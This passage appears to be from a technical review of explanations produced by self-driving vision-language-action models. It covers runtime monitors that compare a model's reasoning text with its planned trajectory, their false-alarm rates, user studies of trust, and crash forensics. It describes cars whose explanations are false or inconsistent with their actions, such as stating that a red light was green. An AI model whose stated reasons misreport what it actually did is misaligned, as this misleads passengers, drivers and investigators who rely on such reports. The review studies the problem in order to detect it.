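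Developers are most likely to violate the condition that tests be independent. At ten frames a second, 50 minutes of video contain 30,000 frames, but perhaps only a few dozen traffic lights. The benchmark by Gangisetty and colleagues has 26,788 question-answer pairs on 520 images. If a model answered them all without a contradiction, the upper bound on its contradiction rate would be about 1 in 9,000 if each pair counted as an independent test, but about 1 in 170 if each image did.

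The scenes must also be a random sample of the driving the claim covers. Tests at junctions in clear daylight don't support claims about driving at night or in glare. Similarly, tests with eight ordinary wordings don't support claims about the unusual wordings an adversarial search might find.

If 30,000 scenes contain a single contradiction, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 scenes in total, with no second contradiction, to make the original claim. If the developer retrains the model on the failed scene, the model has to be tested on new scenes, because it has now been fitted to the original test.

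The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such cautious figures can backfire when someone uses them in further calculations. Suppose one explainer passed 300 scenes without a failure and another failed 30 of 30,000. The first has an upper bound of 1% and the second an observed rate of 0.1%. Someone who treated both numbers as failure rates would conclude that the first explainer was ten times worse and reject it, although it may be better.

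### Text and trajectory on the road

A driving VLA produces a text and a trajectory at every planning step, so a monitor can compare the two even in traffic, where there is no labeled scene and usually no second answer to check against. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum of the University of Virginia examined whether this works, using Alpamayo 1.5.

DriveAlignBench contains 150 pairs of a reasoning text and a 6.4-second trajectory, collected by running the model in AlpaSim, a simulator whose scenes are 3D reconstructions of real drives. The pairs were chosen to cover many kinds of road and maneuver, so percentages from this collection are not estimates for everyday driving.

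A text can serve as a standard for judging the trajectory only if the text itself is sound. Annotators therefore judged each text first, without looking at the trajectory. They called it reliable if the images supported its claims, the maneuver it named was safe, and the reason it gave justified the maneuver. Of the 150 texts, 50 (33.3%) failed. In 43 of those, the images did not support a claim, such as when the text described a vehicle as directly ahead but it was in the next lane. Seven texts named an unsafe maneuver, and six gave a reason that did not justify the maneuver. Some texts failed on more than one condition.

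Reliability depended heavily on the maneuver:

| Maneuver in the text | Reliable texts |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Searching for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The model did well on things that are plainly visible and badly when it had to work out which lane leads where or whether a gap was free. A red light straight ahead is probably one of the easier cases, and one of the paper's examples of a reliable text is about slowing for one. A red arrow that applies to only one of several lanes may be harder.

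The annotators then compared the 100 reliable texts with their trajectories. In 26 cases the trajectory did not include the stated maneuver, for example because it slowed down without reaching the full stop specified in the text. Of the original 150 texts, 74, or about half, were both reliable and carried out.

Of the 26 inconsistent trajectories, 7 (27%) would have created a hazard, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). The counts are small, but the 95% intervals (about 12% to 48% and under 1% to 9%) do not overlap, so the association between inconsistency and hazard is probably real within this collection.

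One person labeled most of the pairs. A second person independently labeled ten of them and agreed with the first on nine of the ten reliability labels and on all the consistency and safety labels. On a later set of hazardous scenes, two annotators agreed on reliability in only 13 of 19 cases, so the labels may be less certain in the scenes where a monitor matters most.

### Three monitors and a curved lane

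Yu and colleagues built three monitors, each with more information than the last.

The first method matches the explanation's text and the car's trajectory to maneuvers from a fixed list, then checks whether the maneuvers agree. It identifies the maneuver in the text with a dictionary of 200 phrases and the maneuver in the trajectory with thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. It misses a maneuver if the text describes it with a phrase that isn't in the dictionary.

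The second monitor gives the text to another model, the judge, along with the car's position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds. The judge scores how well the text matches these data from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. This monitor can handle free wording, but it measures all sideways motion relative to the car's initial heading.

A curved lane shows why this is a problem. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation was that the car would nudge left because a trash bin stuck out into its lane. The planned path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading, so the second monitor raised an alarm. But the lane bends right. Relative to the lane's center, the path went from 0.96 meters on the right to 0.54 meters on the left, a leftward nudge of 1.5 meters, while the lane curved about 8 meters to the right. The same effect may have distorted the KAIST team's comparison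 of stated and planned directions.

The third monitor adds the lane. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map and selects the one that the planned path follows most closely:

$$\text{route} = \arg\min_{j} \sum_{k} e_{k,j}^2$$

Here $e_{k,j}$ is the distance from point $k of the path to the center line of route $j$. The judge then receives these distances as well as the raw positions.

To score the monitors, the researchers used precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of inconsistent pairs that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines them and equals 1 for a perfect monitor:

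$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor caught 21 of the 26 inconsistent pairs and raised false alarms on 4 of the 74 consistent pairs. Its precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.81. Its F1 score of 0.82 was the best in the study, compared with 0.38 for the phrase dictionary. The next table compares the two monitors that use a judge.

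| Judge | F1 without lane data | F1 with lane data | False alarms without lane data | False alarms with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 | 16 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 | 22 |

Giving the judge lane data helped more than using a stronger judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored higher with lane data than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it.

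Some of the remaining errors came from judging too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a text about stopping because the car was still moving at a few centimeters per second. Others came from missing information. When the text was "keep distance to the lead vehicle," the judge had no data about that vehicle, so it treated a mild acceleration as closing the gap. Similarly, when a text mentions a traffic light, the judge receives neither the position of the stop line nor the color of the signal, so it can confirm that the car stops but not that it stops in the right place or for a red light.

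### Checking a plan before the car carries it out

Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. The table gives the median time the lane-aware monitor needed for one verdict and how far a car moving at 10 meters per second travels in that time.

| Judge | Time per verdict | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.102 s | 1 m |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 37.5 m |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 305 m |

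If the car is 25 meters from the stop line when it plans to run the light, it will cross the line before DeepSeek returns a verdict. Qwen3.5-4B ran on a local processor, so none of its delay came from a network. It generated nearly 4,800 tokens per verdict, mostly reasoning before the answer. Yu and colleagues did not time Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, because they ran it in batches.

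Jev 1.14 returns only a probability for each permitted score, without writing any text, which makes it almost fast enough to check every plan. However, it was the least accurate judge, and it took at least 0.156 seconds in one case out of twenty. The measured times exclude matching the path to the map. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since plans made a tenth of a second apart largely overlap, but nobody has established how many a monitor could safely skip.

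Overlapping plans can also be used to reduce false alarms. The researchers tried raising an alarm only when two plans in a row looked inconsistent. On 92 pairs with enough history, and with Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, precision rose from 0.58 to 0.88, while recall fell from 0.88 to 0.60. That works out to 2 false alarms instead of 16, but the monitor also missed 7 of the 22 inconsistencies it had caught before.

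### Seven unsafe plans and eighteen false alarms

A carmaker would care more about danger than about inconsistency. With Claude Opus 5.5, the lane-aware monitor raised an alarm on 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 28% of its alarms (7 of 25) were for unsafe trajectories.

A more accurate judge would hardly raise the share of alarms that involve unsafe plans. Of the 18 alarms on safe trajectories, only 4 wrongly reported an inconsistency. In the other 14, the car did depart from its explanation, but harmlessly. A perfect consistency monitor would have raised 26 alarms, of which 7 (27%) would have involved unsafe plans.

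The share also depends on how common unsafe plans are. In this collection they made up 9% of the reliable pairs, which would be an appalling rate on a real road. Let $\pi$ be the share of unsafe plans, $r$ the share of unsafe plans that raise an alarm (7/9, or 77.8%) and $f$ the share of safe plans that do (18/91, or 19.8%). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of plans that are unsafe | Alarms that point to an unsafe plan |
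|---|---|
| 9 in 100 (the collection) | 28%, or 1 in 3.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8%, or 1 in 26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.39%, or 1 in 255 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |

If 100 of a million plans were unsafe, the monitor would catch 78 of them and raise nearly 198,000 false alarms. At ten plans a second, a car would get about two false alarms every second. Even if the monitor caught all 100 unsafe plans, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 78, it could raise a false alarm on only about one safe plan in 13,000.

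This calculation assumes that both alarm rates carry over from the collection to ordinary driving, that the texts are reliable, and that the monitor checks every plan. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately included many unusual maneuvers, and a car that mostly follows its lane should set off fewer alarms. Successive plans also resemble each other, so the alarms would come in bursts. Even so, the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of thousands before a car could brake hard at every alarm, because needless hard braking endangers the traffic behind.

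The alarm threshold can be set to suit the response that an alarm triggers. When only the lowest score raised an alarm, 77% to 88% of the lane-aware monitor's alarms flagged real inconsistencies, but it found only 27% to 42% of all inconsistencies. Yu and colleagues consider this setting suitable for a disruptive response, such as a fallback maneuver. When any score below 5 raised an alarm, every version of the monitor found at least 88% of the inconsistencies, but only 30% to 46% of the alarms were correct. They consider this setting suitable only for a response that doesn't disrupt driving, such as saving the plan for later review.

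For now, the most realistic use of the alarms seems to be reviewing drives afterward. When few plans are unsafe, a flagged plan is about four times as likely to be unsafe as a randomly chosen one (0.778/0.198), which would save an engineer a lot of searching. Nobody has tested whether a car drives more safely when it acts on the alarms.

Two monitors that do not use the text did worse on the same 100 pairs. SelfOracle, which flags unusual camera images, caught at most 3 of the 9 unsafe trajectories. A rule that raised an alarm whenever another road user was less than two seconds away caught 4, with 33 false alarms. The researchers describe both as simple baselines, and a stronger safety monitor might do better than any they tested.

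They also assembled 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable texts from especially hazardous scenes. Depending on the judge, the lane-aware monitor raised an alarm on 7 to 10 of them, and the version without lane data on 7 to 9. Lane data clearly helped the monitor detect inconsistency, but it made little difference to how well it detected danger on this small set.

### Plans that match their text and are still unsafe

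Two of the 9 unsafe trajectories in the main collection matched their text, as did 5 of the 15 from the hazardous scenes. A perfect consistency monitor would have passed all seven. Their texts were reliable, so the stated maneuver was safe, but the car would have carried it out dangerously. For example, a plan to "stop" might end with the car on the crosswalk.

A false explanation can hide the danger more completely. A consistency monitor would also pass the clip from Atakishiyev and colleagues in which a car ran a red light and the explanation was that the light had turned green.

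The study's main results exclude such cases because the researchers removed unreliable texts before testing the monitors. The full set of 150 pairs included 17 unsafe trajectories, and 8 of these, almost half, were excluded from the test because their texts were unreliable. A car on the road has no annotator to remove such texts. Catching them requires evidence about the scene from something other than the model that wrote the text.

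### Gilpin's subsystems with reasons of their own

In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Gilpin (2020) proposed that each part of a car give reasons for its output and that a separate program settle disagreements between the parts. Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal later presented the design in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). A review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), describes it as detecting anomalies across the whole vehicle, whereas other monitors cover only motion planning.

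The design divides the car into vision, lidar and "tactics" (brakes, steering and power). It works in three steps:

1. A program turns each subsystem's output into simple statements, such as "the object is large" and "the object is moving."
2. A monitor for each subsystem checks these statements against common-sense rules and returns a verdict with its grounds.
3. A program called the synthesizer compares the verdicts. If they conflict, it applies a list of priorities, with the passenger's safety first, then the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency.

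Only the first priority was implemented. Its rule is that the passenger is safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and no large moving object is close by.

Gilpin demonstrated the design on a simulation of the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle. According to the preliminary accident report, the car's sensors registered her about six seconds before the impact, but its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. In the simulation, the vision monitor flagged these changing labels as unreasonable and recommended discounting them. The lidar monitor reported a large moving object to avoid, and the tactics monitor flagged no problem with driving straight on. The synthesizer followed the lidar monitor's report and recommended that the car veer and slow down.

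This example shows how the reasoning works but not how well it would perform. The simulator could not depict a person walking a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data by hand. She also supplied the changing labels herself, based on the accident report.

A second test measured accuracy. Gilpin took nuScenes recordings with 18,538 labeled objects and corrupted about half of them in each frame by either swapping the object's label or changing its size.

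| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subsystem's complaint counts | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One subsystem always wins | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety has priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The priority rule reduced both kinds of error, but the test has the same weakness as the one above, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how many labels are wrong. With half of the objects corrupted, 91% of the alarms were correct. False alarms occurred on 4.8% of all objects, or nearly 10% of the intact ones. At that rate, if only one label in 10,000 were wrong, about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

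The design also requires subsystems with overlapping information. The traffic light is a hard case because lidar doesn't measure the color of a lamp, but other evidence can help. Gilpin's talk *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* gives the example of traffic lights lying on the back of a truck. They are unlit and move at the same speed as the truck, so the car could infer by rule that it needn't stop for them. Similarly, cross traffic flowing through a junction suggests that the car's own light is red.

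A driving VLA has no separate vision subsystem, but a developer could add an independent traffic light detector and compare its output with the text. *Commit2Drive* gives a rough idea of how well this might work. It reports that at red lights, ORION's language part is 95.5% accurate and its perception part is 95.7% accurate. If their errors were independent, the two would disagree about 8% of the time, and both would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. The text would be wrong in about half of the disagreements and the detector in the other half. However, ORION's two parts belong to one model and process the same images, so glare that misleads one will often mislead the other. A detector with its own camera, or a traffic light that broadcasts its color by radio, would be more likely to fail at different times from the text.

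## What wrong and contradictory explanations do to trust

When no monitor catches a false explanation, it reaches a person in the car. Trust is that person's willingness to rely on the car, and it is warranted to the extent that the car drives well in the situation. People overrely on a car when they trust it more than its driving warrants, and underrely when they trust it less. An explanation can raise or lower trust while the driving stays the same, so higher trust in a study isn't necessarily a benefit.

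### Too much trust and too little

Misplaced trust harms a driver using an assistance system differently from a passenger in a robotaxi, because the driver must take over when the system fails, while the passenger has no wheel or brake pedal.

| | Trusts the car too much | Trusts the car too little |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger with no controls | Accepts that the light had turned green, doesn't report the violation and books the same service again | Spends a safe ride in fear, or gives up a car that drives well |
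| Driver who must take over | Reads "stopping for the red light," looks away and brakes too late | Brakes hard or grabs the wheel for no reason and endangers the traffic behind |

At 10 meters per second, hard braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in about 8 meters. If the car is 25 meters from the stop line and isn't slowing, the driver has only about 1.7 seconds to notice and start braking.

How much a wrong explanation should lower trust depends on what caused the error. Suppose a car misreads the light on 1% of its approaches. If a separate explainer names the wrong color 5% of the time regardless of what the planner detected, the chance that the car misread the light is still 1% after a wrong answer. Now suppose the explainer shares the planner's perception software and is wrong on 90% of the approaches where the planner misread the light and 5% of the others. A wrong answer then raises the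 chance of a misreading to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. A passenger who hears "the light is green" at a red light usually can't tell which kind of explainer the car has.

Some displays seem designed more to calm people than to inform them. *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (Heaven, 2020) describes a "pacifier" screen for anxious passengers in an Uber test car, which showed hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue. Such a screen could reassure passengers even if the car had missed a hazard.

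### Wrong explanations of identical drives

A wrong explanation can make people think less of the driving itself. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated car dealing with pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and erratic drivers. An explanation appeared on the dashboard while a synthetic voice read it aloud.

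Each participant watched nine scenarios three times, and only the car's explanation differed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version named a cyclist instead, so the reason was wrong. The third also said the car was "merging right," so both the maneuver and the reason were wrong. The table gives the average ratings out of 10 and the share of cases in which participants would have relied on the car instead of taking control.

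| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong maneuver and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Participants' confidence in the driving fell by 29% when the explanation gave the wrong reason and by 45% when it also described the wrong maneuver. This surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed, but the participants may have been reasonable. A video of at most 30 seconds shows how a car handled one situation, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might handle the next one worse. If the explainer shares the planner's perception software, some loss of confidence is warranted.

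Confidence in the car's driving was about 0.45 points lower when the car wrongly named a maneuver that would have caused a crash than when it wrongly named a harmless one. The paper's discussion describes people as "far less comfortable" in such cases, but the difference in comfort (0.38 points) was not statistically significant.

Although two-thirds of the explanations each participant received were wrong, participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before. The only significant change was that they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

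Because every video had an explanation, the study can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants also saw the same drive three times, which drew attention to the only thing that changed and may have enlarged the effect. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have influenced the ratings, and that people might behave differently in a real car. The participants were young (23.6 years old on average), and none of the scenarios was an ordinary stop at a red light.

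No one seems to have independently replicated the result. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the same averages, but from the same experiment.

### One wrong explanation in 22, or 12 in 24

A smaller study gives a better idea of how many errors passengers tolerate. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality car for three drives of about four minutes each. On one drive, the explanations were too vague to reveal any error. At a red light, for example, the car stopped "because of the traffic sign on my lane." The other two drives had specific explanations. On one of them, the only error in 22 explanations was calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 explanations were wrong. In one of these, the stated reason for moving off was that the traffic light was "switched off," when it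 was green. The car drove safely on all three routes.

The first three rows of the table are average ratings out of 7. The last is the average number of times a participant pressed a button to signal feeling confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Measure | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
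| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The single error had no visible effect on anxiety or perceived safety, so people don't necessarily lose trust in a car after one mistake. But this was about the mildest mistake possible, and being told "the light is green" at a red light might have had a very different effect. When half of the explanations were wrong, anxiety rose by more than a point, and the urge to take over was significantly stronger than with vague explanations, but not significantly stronger than with a single error.

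Omeiza and colleagues expected vague explanations to make people feel safer, partly because earlier research had found that placebo explanations can have similar benefits to real ones, but their results did not support this. They write in the abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference from the drive with one error was only 0.04 points and not significant.

One participant on the error-filled drive wanted to look at the buildings but felt compelled to keep checking the car's decisions. Such vigilance is a burden for a passenger who can't intervene, but it could prevent a crash when a driver has to take over.

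### What CW-Net changed for a safety driver

The best evidence that explanations can correct a driver's beliefs comes from tests with a real car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) present a method called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) and test it on an experimental planner from the company Motional.

The original planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the highest-scoring one. CW-Net replaces the final scoring step. It estimates how strongly each path fits certain named concepts, such as "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist," then computes the score from these estimates alone. A screen shows the estimates for the chosen path as percentages. In simulation, the modified planner drove about as well as the original.

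An experienced safety driver tested the car on a closed course and a private lot. In three situations, the percentages changed how the driver understood or used the car.

In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle." When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on.

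In the second, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before the stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again. The explanation was apparently faithful to the cause of the stop but not grounded in the scene, and it was more informative to the driver than a plausible remark about the cone would have been.

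In the third situation, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. This caution was warranted. Later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. Separate built-in rules had stopped the car each time. If the driver had judged by the stops alone, they would have trusted the planner too much.

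These cases are less conclusive than they appear. The percentages determine the car's path, but their names may not fit what they measure. On test data, only 10% of the scenes that CW-Net labeled "close to another vehicle" were labeled correctly. It was also practically useless at recognizing cyclists, so a low value might have appeared even if the planner handled cyclists well. The test with the parked vehicles used a variant in which the original planner drove and the percentages didn't affect the path. Moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the pickup zone, so that test doesn't fully rule out the driver's first idea.

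The setting was also favorable. A researcher and a support engineer rode along, and the team had chosen an experimental car partly because it was likely to behave unexpectedly. An ordinary driver in traffic has no time to study percentages and can't remove a cone to test a theory.

### The explanation that persuaded people but was wrong

Kenny and colleagues followed the road tests with an online study of 120 people, who watched videos of the three events. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and the other received a neutral statement that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

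However, the participants had no way to check the explanations, so their ratings show only that they accepted what they read, not whether they could have told a true explanation from a false one.

A fourth video, which the researchers left out of the main results, suggests that they couldn't. It showed the car braking for no visible reason, and the explanation again involved "approaching stopped vehicle." Later analysis found that this concept had not caused the braking. The part of the planner that generates possible paths had failed. The explanation still significantly changed people's ratings, as it had for the other videos. The researchers note that it eventually helped them find the real fault, but the participants saw only a convincing explanation that gave the wrong cause. This is an example of overreliance on an explanation, and it would count as a success if researchers measured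 only whether people's beliefs changed.

### Nobody seems to have tested a contradictory pair

There appears to be no published study of how riders react to contradictory explanations like the "red" and "green" answers in the example from Jang and colleagues. Camburu and colleagues write that users "would likely not accept" a car that might explain its acceleration by saying that people are crossing the junction. Their claim is reasonable but remains untested. They offer no data from users, and their example is a single absurd reason, not two contradictory ones.

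Kaufman and colleagues gave each participant incompatible explanations of the same drive, though they weren't trying to test the effect of contradictions. They suggest that this inconsistency may be why participants felt they understood the cars' decisions less well afterward. But participants rated each explanation separately and weren't asked about the conflict. Participants would still have relied on the car in 16% of cases when it misdescribed both its maneuver and its reason, and they would have preferred to take control in 63.5% of cases even when the explanation was correct.

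The closest test of contradictions used written answers from a chatbot. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. But when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people agreed with it less often than when the explanation was consistent or missing.

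A contradiction can be useful because it gives people a reason not to rely on an answer. A passenger whose car calls a traffic light red and then green knows that something is wrong, but may not notice the error if the car calls a red light green both times. In a preliminary study with 16 people, some participants became more confident after a chatbot repeated the same answer. Training a car to give consistent explanations without making them more accurate could therefore make its errors harder to notice.

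The comparison with a car has limits. The contradictions appeared within a single answer that people could read at their own pace, whereas a passenger would have to remember the first answer to notice that the second contradicts it. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these arose naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

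A direct test would be fairly simple. Riders could experience the same stop at a red light and ask about it twice. One group would hear "red" both times, a second would hear "green" both times, and a third would hear one of each. A fourth group would receive no explanation. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of error.

### Fewer explanations, or uncertain ones with a warning

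Kaufman and colleagues conclude that carmakers should deploy explanations only if they are confident the explanations are accurate, "or potentially not at all." Their experiment can't support leaving explanations out, because every drive included them.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) directly tested the effect of silence by comparing two voice assistants with 41 passengers in a virtual-reality car. One assistant announced all six events, such as a pedestrian crossing or a slight slowdown. The other announced one immediately, delayed two announcements by 20 seconds, and left out three. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

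| Measure | Every event | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or stay silent | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Speaking less made the assistant less disruptive without changing average trust. It also made the assistant less useful, but only for the events it left out. Delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones, although a delayed explanation is more likely to be based on the wrong camera frame.

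The average also hides a difference between passengers. Those who already trusted self-driving cars tended to be comfortable with silence, while those who didn't tended to rate the selective assistant's silences poorly. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." In *What's Happening* (2025), an earlier survey of 30 people, 21 said they felt uneasy when they could not understand a car's behavior, and 27 believed explanations would significantly increase their trust. The 27 were only predicting their own feelings, but their answers suggest many people would dislike a silent car.

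Hamid and colleagues tested only correct messages, so their study shows what passengers lose when a car leaves out true information. No one has measured the benefit of leaving out false information.

The alternative is to show an uncertain explanation with a warning. Omeiza and colleagues cite two earlier studies of displays that show how uncertain an automated car is. In one, a heartbeat animation helped operators adjust their trust and stay aware of the situation. In the other, a display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers.

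Those displays showed the car's uncertainty, not doubts about its explanations. The difference matters because a driver who reads "The car may not have detected the traffic light" knows what to look at, which isn't true of "This explanation may be wrong". A warning also has to appear at the right time. In the tests by Mammen and colleagues, glare reduced one model's accuracy but apparently not its confidence, so a warning triggered by low confidence would probably not have appeared.

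The case for fewer explanations seems stronger when the passenger has no controls. The car could announce only the maneuver, taken from its planned path, and give a reason if the passenger asks and the planner's records support one. If the records don't support a reason, the car could say that it can't tell why it made the maneuver. This would reduce false reasons. A passenger who misses an explanation loses some reassurance, but couldn't have used the explanation to prevent a crash. The car should still briefly acknowledge important events, especially for people who find silence worrying.

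Silence is riskier for a driver who must take over. The low value for the cyclist was useful because it revealed a weakness that the car's safe stops had hidden. Drivers probably need warnings about what the car may have failed to detect, if tests have shown the warnings to be reliable. Too many false alarms would teach drivers to ignore the warnings or brake without cause. No study appears to have compared silence, uncertain explanations and specific warnings with real drivers. Such a study should measure late and unnecessary takeovers, because a driver can report high trust in a car and still brake too late.

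## Explanations as evidence after a crash or a run red light

An explanation can still matter long after the drive. Suppose a car goes through a junction and hits another vehicle, and its log contains the sentence "I continued because the light was green." On its own, this sentence fits at least four versions of events:

- The light really was green, and the other vehicle ran a red one.
- The car's perception software classified a red light as green.
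- The perception software classified the light correctly, but the planner used a different state.
- The planner had the correct state and drove on anyway, and the explainer gave a reason that suits driving on.

An investigator who has only the car's explanation can conclude that the system generated it, but not that the light was green, that the car detected a green light, or that the car broke the law.

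### One run red light and five records

Suppose the car is going straight on at a steady 10 meters per second. It is 25 meters from the stop line at 0.0 seconds and crosses it at 2.5 seconds. The log holds five records on a shared clock. The table shows what they contain at 1.5 seconds, when the car is 10 meters from the line.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Camera frames | A red light for traffic going straight and a green arrow for traffic turning left |
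| Signal states reported by perception | Straight: red. Left turn: green |
| Signal state used by the planner | Green |
| Explanation, stamped 1.5 s | "Continuing because the light is green" |
| Trajectory | Straight through the junction at 10 m/s |

The camera frames show that the car ran a red light. The perception software identified the colors of both signals correctly, but the planner used "green," for which driving on is the right response. The fault therefore lies between the perception software and the planner, most likely in the map or code that assigns each signal to a lane. Training the perception software to recognize red lights better wouldn't fix it.

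The explanation in this case is faithful, because it gives the state the planner acted on. But the investigator knows that only from the planner's own record. Other combinations of the five records point to other faults:

| Camera | Perception | Planner used | Explanation | Trajectory | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Green | "The light is green" | Drives on | Perception misread the light |
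| Red | Red | Green | "The light is green" | Drives on | The planner received a wrong or outdated state |
| Red | Red | Red | "The light is green" | Drives on | The planner disregarded the light, and the explanation is false |
| Red | Red | Red | "Stopping for the red light" | Drives on | The planned path departs from the stated maneuver |
| Red | Red | Red | "Stopping for the red light" | Stops at the line | The controller or brakes failed, or a person overrode the plan |
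| Green | Green | Green | "The light is green" | Drives on | None in this car's handling of the signal |

Four of the six rows have the same explanation and the same trajectory, including the one in which the car did nothing wrong. Comparing the text with the trajectory, as a runtime monitor does, can't tell these rows apart. In the row where the trajectory stops at the line, the investigator also needs a record of what the car physically did, such as wheel speeds and pedal positions, because a trajectory is only a plan.

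An explanation's time stamps need as much care as its contents. They should record when the car made the decision, when the camera captured the frame it used, and when the system wrote the explanation. If the camera and planner clocks differ by half a second, the position of a car traveling at 10 meters per second will be off by 5 meters, which could put it on the wrong side of the stop line when the light changed.

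A driving VLA's log may have no separate entries for what perception reported and what the planner used. An investigator would then have only the camera frames, the text and the trajectory, and could not tell which of the three faults produced "the light is green."

### When only the text survives

Reasoning text takes up so much less space than video that a company might be tempted to keep the text and discard the rest. Each of Alpamayo-R1's reasoning texts is about 40 tokens, or 200 characters, so ten a second add up to about 7 megabytes an hour. At the same rate, two cameras at the model's input resolution (448 by 280 pixels, three bytes per pixel) produce about 27 gigabytes an hour before compression, nearly 4,000 times as much. But a car doesn't have to keep all its video, and the last 30 seconds before a crash would take up about 226 megabytes uncompressed.

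How much the text is worth without the other records depends on the explainer. Suppose an investigator knows that the light was red and is considering two faults: perception misread the light ($A$), or the planner disregarded a light that perception had classified correctly ($B$). The text changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{text})}{P(B \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid A)}{P(\text{text} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

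The table uses invented rates for three kinds of explainer and assumes that the two faults were equally likely before the investigator read "the light is green."

| Explainer | Writes "green" after a misreading | Writes "green" after a disregarded red | Chance of a misreading, given "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the color that fits the maneuver | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Partly reflects the planner's state | 95% | 30% | 76% |
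| Fills a template from the planner's record | 99% | 1% | 99% |

An explainer that chooses the light's color to match the maneuver gives no evidence about the fault. Before release, a developer could measure how often each fault produces a given explanation by deliberately inserting the faults and recording the explanations. No one appears to have published such rates for a driving system at red lights, so an investigator today would have to guess how far to rely on the explanation.

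### When the text comes after the event

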